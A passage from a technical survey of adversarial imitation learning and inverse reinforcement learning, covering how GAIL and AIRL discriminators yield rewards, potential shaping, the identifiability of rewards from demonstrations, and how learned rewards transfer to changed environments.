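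The table also shows a trade-off. With a large λ, the reward is easy to measure but explains the learned policy rather than the expert's. At λ = 0.1, the gap of 1.15 correctly explains someone who goes left 76% of the time. A small λ corrects this but makes the reward hard to measure. On Reacher, Ho and Ermon used λ = 0.001, at which a gap of 1.386 would appear as a difference of about 0.0007 in D. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.0007 takes about half a million independent samples, and their smallest Reacher dataset had about 200 state-action pairs. A neural network helps by pooling information across similar pairs, but its approximation errors could easily be larger than 0.0007. Dividing by λ to recover the reward then multiplies those errors by a thousand.

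Fu and colleagues used entropy weights of 0.1 and 1.0 in their experiments, so a GAIL discriminator at its saddle point would not have been flat. But they tested GAIL in altered environments by transferring its policy, not by training a new agent on the rescaled reward, so their results don't show how useful that reward would have been.

The one-half result also applies only to state-action pairs that the expert visits. Suppose the expert always goes left. When λ is above zero, the policy still occasionally goes right, and since the expert never does, the best discriminator gives D = 0 and a reward of zero for that action. The reward for left tends to 0.693 as λ approaches zero, so the gap between the two rewards does not vanish, and dividing it by λ gives a gap that grows without limit. This fits the earlier finding that no finite reward makes a perfectly consistent expert soft-optimal.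 If λ is zero throughout training and the policy matches the expert exactly, neither goes right, so the training objective does not constrain D for that action, and its value depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Which reward the limit selects

A gap of 1.386 fits rewards of 1.386 and 0 as well as rewards of 5 and 3.614. GAIL's regulariser determines which of them the rescaled reward approaches. Expanding its penalty on each expert visit to second order around the minimum, r = log 2, gives

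penalty ≈ 2 log 2 + (r − log 2)²

Now write r = log 2 + λR, so that R is the rescaled reward measured from its flat value. Apart from a constant and terms that shrink faster, the IRL problem inside GAIL is to choose R to maximise

λ ( E_{π_E}[R] − max over π of ( E_π[R] + H(π) ) ) − λ² Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s,a) R(s,a)²

When λ is small, the first part outweighs the second. The first part reaches its maximum exactly when the expert is soft-optimal for R, and that maximum is the same for every such R. Among these rewards, the λ² part selects the one with the smallest sum of squares, weighted by how often the expert visits each pair. The argument requires an expert who visits every pair, because otherwise the expert is not soft-optimal for any finite R.

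In the 80/20 example, the two rewards must differ by 1.386, and the weighted sum of squares is smallest when they average zero over the expert's choices. The rewards are then 0.277 for left and −1.109 for right. Subtracting log 2 from the unrounded rewards in the λ = 0.01 row and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.28 and −1.08, which are already close to these values.

The tie-break is unrelated to what the expert wants. If the true rewards were 5 and 3.614, the limit would still be 0.277 and −1.109. IQ-Learn learns a Q-function directly and penalises the squared reward on the expert's data. Kang makes the same criticism of this method, that the penalty selects whichever equivalent reward it penalises least, which does not identify the true one. Since that penalty also weights squared rewards by the expert's visits, IQ-Learn with a weak penalty and GAIL with a small λ should tend toward the same reward.

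### Filling in the policy's own probabilities

Changing the discriminator can also avoid the problem. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano et al., 2016) showed that a sampling-based algorithm for maximum entropy IRL is equivalent to a generative adversarial network whose discriminator receives the generator's probability density as an input. An ordinary discriminator has to estimate the ratio of two unknown densities from samples. But when the generator is a policy, its probability for any action can be computed exactly, so the discriminator only has to learn the expert's density.

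Finn and colleagues worked with whole trajectories. For a single state-action pair, the discriminator takes the form

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) )

Here f is a neural network with unrestricted output, and π is the current policy. When the policy matches the expert, the best discriminator still gives one half everywhere. But D = 1/2 now requires exp f(s,a) = π(a|s), and the policy is by then the expert's, so

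f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s)

If the expert is soft-optimal, f is the advantage A(s,a). In the 80/20 example, f is −0.223 for left and −1.609 for right. The gap is 1.386 and does not need to be divided by a small λ. Both values are 0.50 lower than the ones GAIL approaches in the limit, but this shift does not affect behaviour.

Fu and colleagues built their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), on this discriminator. Its output is therefore also one half everywhere at the optimum, the same property for which they reject GAIL's discriminator. This constant output rules out recovering the reward from D alone, but the structured form lets one recover it from D and the policy π together.

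The policy in AIRL receives the reward log D − log(1 − D). Substituting the formula for D turns this into f − log π, and averaging −log π over the policy's actions gives its entropy. The policy therefore maximises f plus an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1, even though no bonus was added explicitly. The reward f also explains the expert, since f = log π_E is one of the solutions of unregularised IRL.

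Kang notes that the advantage contains exactly the same information as the expert's action probabilities, which behavioural cloning estimates without a discriminator. A perfectly trained f is therefore no better as evidence about the expert's reward than a perfect clone. The advantage also combines an action's immediate reward with the value of the state it leads to, and AIRL's full version adds a term to try to separate the two.

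Nor does f equal the advantage throughout training. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator satisfies D/(1 − D) = ρ_E/ρ_π. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the expert's and the policy's total visits to state s. Inserting the structured form gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s) / d_π(s) )

With a single state, the extra term is zero, so f is correct even while the policy is poor. With several states, the term makes f 0.69 too low for every action wherever the policy spends twice as long as the expert. The error disappears only when the policy and the expert visit each state equally often. Gleave and Toyer similarly caution that f is not guaranteed to be an advantage function before training converges. Kang traces the difficulty to the step from trajectories to single state-action pairs. A true classifier of single transitions would have to account for every time and history that could lead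 to them, so the structured form is a convenient local substitute.

A discriminator that judges whole trajectories works badly in practice. Fu and colleagues trained three methods on 50 demonstrations each and scored them on the true reward. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the expert scored 1,811 and random actions scored −988. The trajectory version scored −671, GAIL 1,643 and AIRL 1,840. Fu and colleagues found that the trajectory discriminator overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal. AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well across the four tasks, so learning an explicit f did not noticeably harm imitation.

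### The reward during training

Training may not reach the optimum described above. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) show in *C-GAIL* that GAIL cannot converge to the desired equilibrium, and report that its training loss oscillates. They add a regularisation term, derived from control theory, that speeds up convergence and narrows the oscillations. The discriminator saved at the end of an ordinary GAIL run is therefore likely to reflect where the policy happened to be when training stopped.

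In the 80/20 example, suppose the policy has overshot and goes left 90% of the time. The best discriminator then gives GAIL rewards of 0.636 for left and 1.099 for right. Right gets the higher reward even though the expert prefers left, because GAIL's reward measures the current policy's errors, and this policy goes right too rarely. If the reward were frozen at this moment, a new agent trained on it would prefer the expert's less common action.

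Errors that the policy has already corrected cause a different problem. A robot learning to walk falls constantly at first, and the discriminator learns to give falling a low reward. Once the policy stops falling, its samples no longer contain falls, so later updates can change the discriminator's output for falls without raising its loss. Fu and colleagues say that the reward loses the signal it gave to earlier policies, which makes a final reward difficult to optimise from scratch. A new agent starts out making those same early mistakes. They partly remedied this by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

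### A probe of a trained discriminator

Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, examined a GAIL discriminator trained for a robotic version of Klask, a table game in which two players move pegs with magnets under the board and try to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. They trained GAIL for about five million steps in simulation. They then took recorded expert moves, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and recomputed the discriminator's output for each distance.

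The discriminator's output fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball (rank correlation −1.0), so it had learned that expert players stay near the ball. But its outputs ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. GAIL's reward therefore ranged from 0.693 to about 0.739, a difference of less than 0.05 between the best and worst distances.

The policy played badly, even though the discriminator's outputs were close to the constant one half that a perfect imitator would produce. This policy drifted passively towards the centre of the board and commanded the maximum speed of 1 metre per second on 99.65% of steps, while the simulated expert never exceeded 0.2. Sohm and colleagues say the discriminator may have told the two apart by speed alone, and they decline to attribute the poor play to the narrow range. They had also frozen the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's samples rose above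 75%, which limits how confident it can become. A value of D near one half is therefore weak evidence of successful imitation, since a discriminator that is insensitive to the relevant feature gives the same value.

Sohm and colleagues suggest that such probes could help engineers choose reward terms, and note that the simulated expert's reward had included a bonus for staying near the ball. The ranking is a reasonable way to choose features to try, but it is much weaker evidence of what a player wants, because someone who cared only about scoring would also stay near the ball in order to score. The proximity bonus faded during the expert's training, while the rewards for goals did not.

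### Reward forms and the length of an episode

GAIL's −log(1 − D) is one of several formulas for turning a discriminator's output into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them as functions of the log-odds x = log D − log(1 − D). For the best discriminator, x equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π). The table gives each formula's value at a perfect match and at a pair that the policy visits ten times as often as the expert, where D = 1/11.

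| Reward | At D = 1/2 | At D = 1/11 | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.693 | 0.095 | Positive only |
| log D | −0.693 | −2.398 | Negative only |
| x, used in AIRL | 0 | −2.303 | Either |
| −x eˣ, used in FAIRL | 0 | 0.230 | Either |

Each formula gives a constant reward at a perfect match. In an environment that never ends, adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. But many tasks end, for example when a robot falls or reaches its goal. Gleave and Toyer note that AIRL's training data omit the final state in which an episode comes to rest, so the discriminator cannot learn a reward for that state. Ending an episode is therefore worth zero by default.

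The sign of the reward therefore affects whether the agent prolongs or ends an episode. With γ = 0.9, a constant 0.693 per step adds up to 6.93 over an endless episode, which the agent loses by stopping. Under log D, the same behaviour totals −6.93, and the agent can avoid this penalty by stopping at once. GAIL's formula favours long episodes even when the extra steps are unlike the expert's. An agent that waits in front of a finish line ten times as long as the expert still gains 0.095 per step. In a walking task that ends when the agent falls, however, this bias rewards staying upright before the agent has learned anything from the demonstrations. An apparent preference for survival may thus come from the formula and not from the expert.

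*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this kind of implicit bias as a general problem in adversarial imitation. The bias helps in some environments and hurts in others. The method uses a reward designed to be unbiased. It also reuses old experience, which reduced the number of interactions with the environment by a factor of 10 on average.

The difference x has no constant bias once the policy matches the expert perfectly, but it is biased before then. Early in training, most of the policy's state-action pairs look unlike the expert's, so most values of x are negative and the agent again gains by ending the episode. Chirra and colleagues think this is probably why x and log D did poorly on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games whose episodes vary in length. On simulated robots with episodes fixed at 1,000 steps, where no policy can end an episode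 early, x did slightly better than GAIL's formula. FAIRL's formula did poorly on both, probably because its reward falls exponentially wherever the expert visits a pair more than the policy does.

They also searched for a better formula automatically. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of existing formulas with their scores and wrote new ones that combined them. The score was the distance between the expert's behaviour and that of a policy trained with the formula on one MinAtar game, Space Invaders. After 200 candidates and three hours, the best formula was

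r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

The sigmoid of x is D, so this formula equals D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). It lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.25 when the policy matches the expert perfectly. On the game used for the search, it brought the policy's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL's formula did and raised the score by 12.5%. It also did better than the older formulas on the other MinAtar games and on most measures for the simulated robots. Its advantage was less consistent when Chirra and colleagues changed how they regularised the discriminator, and it beat GAIL's formula under three of five schemes. It has no theoretical guarantee because it does not correspond to a standard measure of distance between distributions.

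Their explanation concerns how the two formulas reward poor behaviour. During training, most values of x lay between −1 and 0, which corresponds to D between 0.27 and 0.5. A tail reached −2, which they associate with nearly random actions. At x = −2, GAIL's formula still gives 18% of the reward for a perfect match, while the new one gives less than 1%. The new formula therefore gives the policy little reward for repeating nearly random actions, which probably makes its learning steadier.

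A better formula for converting the discriminator's output D into a reward can improve imitation without revealing more about the expert's reward. Because D is its only input, the formula assigns the same reward to any two state-action pairs with the same D. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, D is the same for every pair the expert visits.

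## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

GAIL's rescaled reward and AIRL's f assign different values to the 80/20 expert's two actions, but both explain its behaviour, because only the difference of 1.386 between the actions' rewards affects the choice. With a single state, such rewards differ by a constant, which is easy to ignore, but when there are several states, rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well can imply different goals for the expert.

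### Ambiguity and shortage of data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines this ambiguity exactly. It treats a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to the data it would produce. For demonstrations, f(r) is the policy of an expert whose reward is r, or the distribution of trajectories that this policy generates. With unlimited data from an expert whose true reward is r*, a learner knows f(r*) exactly, but every reward r with f(r) = f(r*) fits the data as well as r* does. These rewards form an equivalence class, and the reward is ambiguous (or "partially identifiable") if the class has more than one member.

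More data makes the estimate of the gap more precise but does not resolve the ambiguity, because the choices depend only on the gap. For the 80/20 expert, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.25 after 100 observed choices and about 0.025 after 10,000. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) therefore separates estimating the policy from the actions and inferring the reward from the policy. The first step can be done by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state, if the expert keeps returning to every state. The ambiguity arises in the second step, even when the policy is known perfectly.

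A better algorithm can't remove this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from the data leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the data does. This applies to Q-functions, discriminators and any reward extracted from them. If two sound algorithms return different rewards from the same unlimited demonstrations, the difference comes from how they choose among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well.

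### One free number for each state

The size of the class follows from the exact-matching problem behind GAIL, in which the rewards are the multipliers on one constraint per state-action pair. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 constraints and 40 rewards. But the policy's visits already obey one flow equation per state, so 10 of the constraints are redundant. Redundant constraints don't have unique multipliers, so the rewards are determined only up to 10 free numbers.

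To see which changes to the reward this allows, write x(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) − ρ(s,a) for the expert's extra visits compared with some rival policy. Both occupancies satisfy the flow equations with the same starting distribution, so subtracting one set from the other gives, for every state s,

Σ_a x(s,a) − γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s|s',a') x(s',a') = 0

Now multiply the equation for each state by any number Φ(s), add up all the equations, and collect the terms that contain the same x(s,a):

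Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) ( Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')] ) = 0

Here E[Φ(s')] is the average of Φ over the states that can follow s and a. The sum is the expert's lead over the rival under a reward equal to the bracketed term, and it is zero for every rival. Adding the bracketed term to any reward, or subtracting it, therefore leaves the expert's lead over every rival unchanged. The IRL game depends on the reward only through that lead, so a reward that solved the game still solves it after this change.

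This change is potential shaping, usually written

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

The ten free numbers are the values of the function Φ, called a potential, which assigns one number to each state. If all ten equal c, shaping only adds the constant −(1−γ)c to every reward. The other nine degrees of freedom change the rewards of some state-action pairs relative to others.

Cao and colleagues reach the same total by counting what an observer sees. Each state has four action probabilities that sum to one, so a policy has three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. These determine 30 combinations of the 40 unknown rewards, but not necessarily any single reward.

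### Every reward that fits

This argument shows that shaping never changes the behaviour. It leaves open whether some other change could also go unnoticed. For a soft-optimal expert, the answer comes from the softmax rule, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q(s,a) by r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

Any reward that explains π must have this form, where V is the reward's soft value function. Cao and colleagues prove the converse, that for any function V of states, π is soft-optimal for the reward r given by the formula. Under this r, Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). Since the probabilities π(a|s) sum to one, log Σ_a exp Q(s,a) = V(s), as the definition of a soft value requires, and the softmax rule then returns π. Two rewards built from different choices of V differ by potential shaping, so for a known environment and discount factor, π determines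 the reward up to potential shaping.

V can be anything, so a policy contains no information about it. An observer learns how the expert ranks the actions in each state, but not which states the expert prefers. Cao and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. The expert may favour an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and the action's probability depends only on the two combined.

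The simplest choice is V = 0, which gives r = log π. This reward is both the multiplier from the exact-matching problem and the f that AIRL learns. It describes an agent for whom every state is worth the same, so the immediate reward must include all the consequences of an action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses it as a convenient representative of the class. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods set action probabilities in proportion to exp r, and so implicitly assume that the demonstrator is short-sighted. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects a member of the class by least squares, much as GAIL does when λ is small. Such conventions make the reward unique, which helps in proving that an estimate converges.

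*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions in tasks with a fixed number of steps. If the reward may change from step to step, the potential may too, so its value can be chosen freely for every state at every step.

### A corridor with three explanations

A corridor has two cells, 1 and 2, followed by a goal G where the episode ends. In each cell the agent can move right or stay. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for entering G, the best plan is to move right every time. The table shows this reward and two shaped versions of it. The potential of G has to be zero because no later step could cancel a nonzero potential there.

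| | Wants G | Dislikes waiting | Wants cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(1) and Φ(2) | 0 and 0 | 0.9 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reward for right in cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Reward for staying in cell 1 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Reward for right in cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for staying in cell 2 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Best return from cell 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Best return from cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three agents walk straight to G. If they are soft-optimal instead, with the same entropy bonus, all three are equally likely to stay put in any given cell. But the second agent gets no reward for reaching G and moves only to avoid the penalty for standing still. The third gets all of its reward for reaching cell 2 and continues to G to avoid the penalty for staying.

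The behaviour is the same because the added terms cancel along any trajectory:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The agent gains the potential of each state when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and this is the same for every plan that begins there.

With four reward values and two free potentials, behaviour can determine only two quantities. In this corridor, they are the amounts by which waiting once in each cell before moving on lowers the total. Under each of the three rewards, these are 0.1 for cell 2 and 0.09 for cell 1. An observer can measure both from how often a soft-optimal agent waits, but can't tell whether waiting lowers the total because G is good, because cell 2 is good or because waiting itself is bad.

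The last two rows matter to anyone who cares about the agent's welfare. If the agents could choose where to start, the first would pick cell 2, the third would pick cell 1, and the second would have no preference. An observer could watch them forever without seeing this difference, because they all always move right.

Shaping began as a tool for training agents. A robot that gets a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before reaching it, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this practice to rewards that did not come from a potential. Suppose an engineer adds a reward of 0.5 for every step that ends in cell 2. Staying there forever then gives a return of 5, while moving on to G gives only 1, so the best policy never finishes the task. Potential shaping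 prevents this by subtracting the potential of the cell where each step starts. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. When the environment is fixed and known, as in IRL, other changes may also preserve it.

Adding a constant to every reward can make an agent prolong an episode, as GAIL's always-positive reward can, because adding a constant is not potential shaping when episodes end. Adding 0.2 to every reward in the corridor by shaping would require a potential of −2 in every state, including G, but G's potential must be zero. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, therefore calls constant shifts harmless only when the number of steps is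 fixed or otherwise controlled.

### Experts who make no mistakes

A soft-optimal expert's mistakes are informative, because their frequency depends on how much they cost. An expert who always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best. For such an expert, Skalse and colleagues describe the class by a condition on a new value function Ψ. A reward r' fits if there is some Ψ for which

r'(s,a) + γ E[Ψ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

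holds for every state and action, with equality exactly for the expert's best actions. In the corridor, one can choose Ψ(1) and Ψ(2) freely and set the rewards for moving right to Ψ(1) − 0.9Ψ(2) and Ψ(2). The rewards for staying then only have to lie below 0.1Ψ(1) and 0.1Ψ(2). If entering G pays 1, staying in cell 2 could pay 0.09 or cost 1,000, and the expert would still move right every time.

With 10 states, 4 actions and a single best action in each state, ten values are again free, but the remaining 30 numbers now have only upper limits. All 40 rewards can vary at once within those limits, because the observer has 30 inequalities instead of the 30 equations a soft-optimal expert would provide.

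The class grows further if actions can tie for optimal. Skalse and colleagues assume that the expert takes each optimal action some of the time, so an agent with zero reward everywhere would occasionally stay in cell 2. Without that assumption, the zero reward fits every expert, as in Ng and Russell's description of the class.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this kind of one-sided freedom also appears with other models of the expert. In their example with rewards of 0 and 2, an expert with a squared penalty never takes the worse action, so an observer can lower that action's reward by any amount and still explain the behaviour. Constraints have a similar effect. If a rule caps the better action at 75% of choices, a soft-optimal expert who would otherwise choose it more often chooses it exactly 75% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the rule underestimates the reward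 gap as log 3, or about 1.10, while one who does know can conclude only that the gap is at least that large.

### Next states and unvisited states

So far, the reward has depended only on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the next state, so it can change in more ways without changing behaviour. Suppose a driver must decide whether to take a shortcut before finding out if it is clear or blocked, which are equally likely. Only the shortcut's average reward affects the choice. An average of 1 could mean a reward of 1 in both cases, 3 when the road is clear and −1 when it is blocked, or even −1 when it is clear and 3 when it is blocked. Skalse and colleagues use the term S'-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state, for changes that keep this average the same. These include any change to the reward for an impossible transition.

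Demonstrations also give no information about states the expert never visits. A soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action and so reaches every reachable state, which leaves the reward free only in the unreachable ones. An optimal expert may never enter many of the reachable states, and rewards there can vary widely as long as the expert's path remains the best one. Suppose cell 2 has a door to a side room, and the expert always walks past it to G for a reward of 1. The room may be worth nothing, or it may be worth 50 if going through the door has a reward below −44, since a reward of exactly −44 would make the two choices equal (0.9 × 50 − 44 = 1).

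| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that the observer cannot detect |
|---|---|
| A soft-optimal expert's policy in every state | Potential shaping and redistribution over next states |
| A soft-optimal expert's trajectories | The same, plus any change to unreachable transitions |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An optimal expert's trajectories | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |

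The first two rows also hold for "Boltzmann-rational" experts, a common alternative to soft-optimal ones. These experts apply the softmax rule to ordinary Q-values, which are the expected returns when behaviour is optimal from the next step onward.

### Scale and temperature

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is optimal, so an optimal expert reveals nothing about the overall size of the rewards. A soft-optimal expert does reveal it, but only to an observer who knows the strength of the entropy bonus. With a bonus of strength λ, often called the temperature, the formula for the compatible rewards becomes

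r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

Doubling both λ and V doubles every reward and leaves the policy as it was. In the corridor with a reward of 1 for entering G and λ = 0.1, a soft-optimal agent in cell 2 moves right on 65% of steps. A reward of 10 with λ = 1 produces exactly the same behaviour. An observer who assumes λ = 1, as much of the IRL literature does, would therefore credit the first agent with ten times its actual interest in G. (If the reward really were 1 with λ = 1, the agent would move right on only 22% of steps, because it collects the entropy bonus only while the episode lasts.)

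The size of a recovered reward is thus measured in units of the expert's randomness, so comparing two people's rewards requires assuming how random each person's choices are. For example, a commuter who cares a lot about arriving early but chooses erratically can behave just like one who hardly cares but chooses carefully.

The inferred reward also depends on the discount factor γ. An observer who sees the agent's behaviour in cell 2, and correctly assumes that λ = 0.1 and that staying earns no reward, would infer a reward of 1 for entering G when assuming γ = 0.9, but about 10.4 when assuming γ = 0.99. A more patient agent loses a smaller share of the reward by waiting, so the reward must be larger to explain why it doesn't wait more often.

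### The same result in economics

Economists knew of this ambiguity well before machine-learning researchers characterised it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to papers by Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). In this literature, the first step is to take the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities:

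log( π(a|s) / π(a'|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a')

We can infer the differences between Q-values in the same state from an agent's choices, but one Q-value per state remains unknown, so ten states again leave ten numbers missing. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving, for agents who respond to hidden shocks, that two rewards produce the same choices only if they differ by a shaping term built from a function of the state. Cao and colleagues acknowledge Magnac and Thesmar's result as similar, and trace the general question back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal control.

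The count is also right only if the observer knows the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about what each action leads to. With 10 states and 4 actions, an observer who knows neither must infer 360 independent transition probabilities and the discount factor as well as the 40 rewards, still from the policy's 30 numbers. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers usually fix the discount factor in advance and assume that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Economists then typically assume the reward of one action in each state, which supplies the 10 missing numbers.

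Rawat and Rust also mention r = log π, which they call a "trivial estimator". It always fits the observed choices perfectly, but it generally differs from the true reward. Testing a recovered reward by its fit to behaviour in the original environment therefore can't show that it is the true one, since every reward in the class fits that behaviour perfectly.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues describe a use as a second function, g, which turns a reward into the answer someone needs, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the class leads to the same answer, that is, if f(r) = f(r*) always implies g(r) = g(r*). They call this the ambiguity tolerance of the use.

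The ambiguity is harmless when the goal is to improve on the demonstrations. Always moving right is optimal under every reward that explains the hesitating agent in the corridor. A learner can pick any of these rewards, compute the optimal policy and earn more than the expert under the expert's own reward, without knowing whether the expert wanted G or disliked waiting. The learner doesn't need to know the temperature either, because the scale of the reward doesn't affect the optimal policy. This still relies on the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal.

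Someone who sees an expert always move right can't predict how often a noisier agent with the same reward would wait, because the expert would act the same way whether waiting lowered the return slightly or greatly. Skalse and colleagues arrange data sources and uses in a partial order, placing those that distinguish more rewards above those that distinguish fewer. An optimal expert's trajectories are near the bottom, so they are poor evidence about the reward. An engineer who only wants to reproduce such trajectories in the same environment can use almost any source of data, because that task also requires distinguishing few rewards.

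Potential shaping is milder than the other reward changes possible with an optimal expert, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and so preserves the ranking of all policies. Skalse and colleagues note that this helps in practice because reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy. If two rewards have the same best policy but rank the others differently, an imperfect learner may do well under one and badly under the other. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same property to train policies that hold up under uncertainty about the reward. It treats rewards that differ only by shaping as one, so that training does not guard against differences that could never affect behaviour.

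Rewards in the same shaping class can differ in how easy they are to learn from. An agent that starts in cell 1 with the original corridor reward gets no signal until it first enters G, whereas the version that penalises waiting gives feedback on every step. A recovered reward may therefore train a new agent faster or slower than the true reward, even though both eventually lead to the same policy.

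Other questions cannot be answered while the ambiguity remains. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) contrast imitation with attempts to understand a person's motives, where the inferred preferences have to be the real ones. They add that people can have several reasons for doing the same thing, so we should expect some ambiguity whatever the method. In the corridor example, whether the agent wants G and where it would prefer to start both differ from one column of the table to the next.

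Rawat and Rust report that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every reward that explains the observed behaviour, while others depend on which of those rewards the observer picks.

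## Separating the reward from the environment it was learned in

The transition rule, which determines where actions lead, often changes while the aim stays the same. For example, a road closes, a robot damages a leg, or a policy trained in a simulator has to run on real hardware. The terms that potential shaping adds to a reward cancel in the environment where the expert acted, but they may not cancel after such a change.

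### A swap that reverses the right choice

Fu and colleagues show this with three states, S, A and B, and no discounting (γ = 1). In S, the agent chooses between action a, which leads to A, and action b, which leads to B. From A or B, the only move is back to S. The true reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best plan is always to choose a. Shaping with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1 moves the reward from the return to S to the choice made there.

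| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a in S | 0 | 1 |
| Action b in S | 0 | −1 |
| Return from A | 1 | 0 |
| Return from B | −1 | 0 |

Under both rewards, a round trip through A earns 1 and a round trip through B earns −1, so we can't tell from the expert's behaviour which reward it was optimising. If the two actions swap destinations, an agent trained on the true reward switches to b, but one trained on the shaped reward still receives 1 for choosing a, so it keeps going to B and loses 1 in true reward on every trip.

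The shaped reward pays for a because a used to lead somewhere valuable. In general, a shaped reward carried into a new environment equals

r(s,a) + γ E_new[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) + γ ( E_old[Φ(s')] − E_new[Φ(s')] )

The first three terms are the true reward with correct shaping for the new environment, so they leave the optimal policy unchanged. The last term is the error. It is zero for any action whose outcomes have not changed. For other actions, it replaces the potential of the new destination with that of the old one. In the example, it adds 2 to the reward for a and subtracts 2 from the reward for b, so the agent chooses a instead of b.

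Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, point out that this error depends on the form of the reward. If the shaped reward depends on the state the agent actually reaches, giving 1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B regardless of the action, the agent would correctly choose b after the swap. The error arises when the learner computes the shaping from the old transitions and stores the result as a function of the state and action alone.

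### Rewards that depend on the next state

Letting the learned reward depend on the next state introduces the other ambiguity from the previous section, although it seems to solve the problem. Demonstrations reveal only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that for any true reward, any old and new transition rules, and any table of target values L(s,a), there is a reward function that meets two conditions. It has the same averages as the true reward under the old rule, and for every state and action whose outcomes changed, it averages exactly L(s,a) under the new rule.

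The proof needs two linear equations for each such state and action, one fixing the average under the old probabilities and the other fixing it under the new ones. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

The shortcut in the previous section's driving example is clear or blocked with equal probability and has an average reward of 1. After roadworks finish, it is clear 80% of the time. Rewards of 166 for a clear road and −164 for a blocked one average 1 before the change and 100 after it. Rewards of −166 and 168 also average 1 before the change, but −99.2 after it. Both pairs of rewards fit the driver's past behaviour perfectly. When an action always had the same outcome in the old environment, the demonstrations don't constrain the rewards for its other possible outcomes. In the three-state example, action a never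 led to B, so any reward for that transition fits the demonstrations.

Theorem 4.2 therefore rules out a general guarantee, even for small changes such as moving from a simulator to a real robot. However, the theorem allows rewards of any size, and limiting them would help a great deal. If the observer knows that each outcome's reward lies between −5 and 5, the shortcut's new average must lie between −1.4 and 3.4.

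This freedom disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and action, and potential shaping is then the remaining ambiguity for a soft-optimal expert. Skalse and colleagues caution that this restriction makes a substantive assumption about the true reward, which may not hold.

### How AIRL separates reward from potential

AIRL goes a step further and restricts the reward to the state alone. In its simpler version, the learned function f ends up equal to the expert's advantage, which includes the value of wherever each action used to lead. The full version builds f from two parts:

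f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γ h(s') − h(s)

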